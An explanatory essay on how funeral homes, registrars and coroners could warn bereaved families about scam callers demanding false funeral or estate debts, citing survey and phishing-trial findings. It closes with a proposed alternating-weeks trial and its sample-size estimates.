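A funeral home is in the best position to warn a family about false funeral bills, because it knows what the family owes and meets them before most impostors call. The warning needs to come when the family hands over the obituary text, because impostors can call soon after it is published. Motto's caller rang the morning after her husband's obituary appeared, and she told Fox News that she hadn't realised she was opening herself up to a scam.

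The contract could include the warning, along with the total owed, how the firm takes payment, a promise never to demand money by phone at short notice, and the number to ring if anyone does. It could add AARP's point that survivors generally don't owe a dead relative's debts. The estate owes them, though survivors may be liable for loans they also signed, for joint accounts, or under some states' property rules. AARP's point would help against callers who invent a debt to the tax office or Veterans Affairs, which the funeral home would know nothing about.

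Other offices can reach people funeral homes miss. A registrar sees nearly every family, including those who arrange a cremation without a service. Registrars could also give new parents a note on checking for credit in their child's name. Hospital staff meet the family earlier, perhaps too early for anyone to take in advice about fraud. The coroner in Chattooga County, Georgia, issued a public alert, which AM 1180 Radio carried, but most people who heard it had no funeral to arrange, and some who needed it later will have forgotten it.

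Some evidence suggests that knowing about a scam beforehand helps people avoid it. In the Better Business Bureau survey, 9% of the people who had already heard of the scam lost money, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. If the knowledge caused the whole difference, it prevented nearly three-quarters of the losses in that group. The effect was probably smaller, because people who follow news about scams are likely to be more cautious in other ways. Respondents had mostly learned about fraud from news stories and other people, and seldom from brochures, so funeral directors may do more good by warning families aloud than by giving them a leaflet.

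General phishing training can leave many people open to tailored messages. Even after a warning and training material, about one in ten Braunschweig employees clicked on an AI-tailored email, and nearly one in four clicked on an email tailored by a human. The trial had no untrained group, so it's unclear how much the training helped. BIFOLD wants training to include personalized attacks. It also wants organisations to assume that some accounts will still be compromised and to limit the damage, which a family can't easily do.

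A family warned by a funeral home has to watch for one kind of call for a few weeks and ring a number if it comes, whereas an employee has to stay alert to every kind of message for years. FedPayments Improvement says messages work best when they arrive at the moment they matter. This is plausible, but its advice to banks cites no trial of the idea.

Funeral homes could run that trial fairly cheaply. Each home would give the spoken warning to families in alternate weeks and, when a family settled its bill, ask whether anyone had called to ask for money and whether the family had paid. If one family in 20 gets such a call and a quarter of those pay, researchers would need about 7,400 families to detect a warning that halves the number who pay. Some 50 homes that each arrange 150 funerals a year could supply that many in a year. If only one family in 100 gets a call, researchers would need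 about 38,000.

The test would not require sending a grieving person a false bill. Families in the comparison weeks would get what most families get now, and every funeral home could use the results to decide whether to give the warning.
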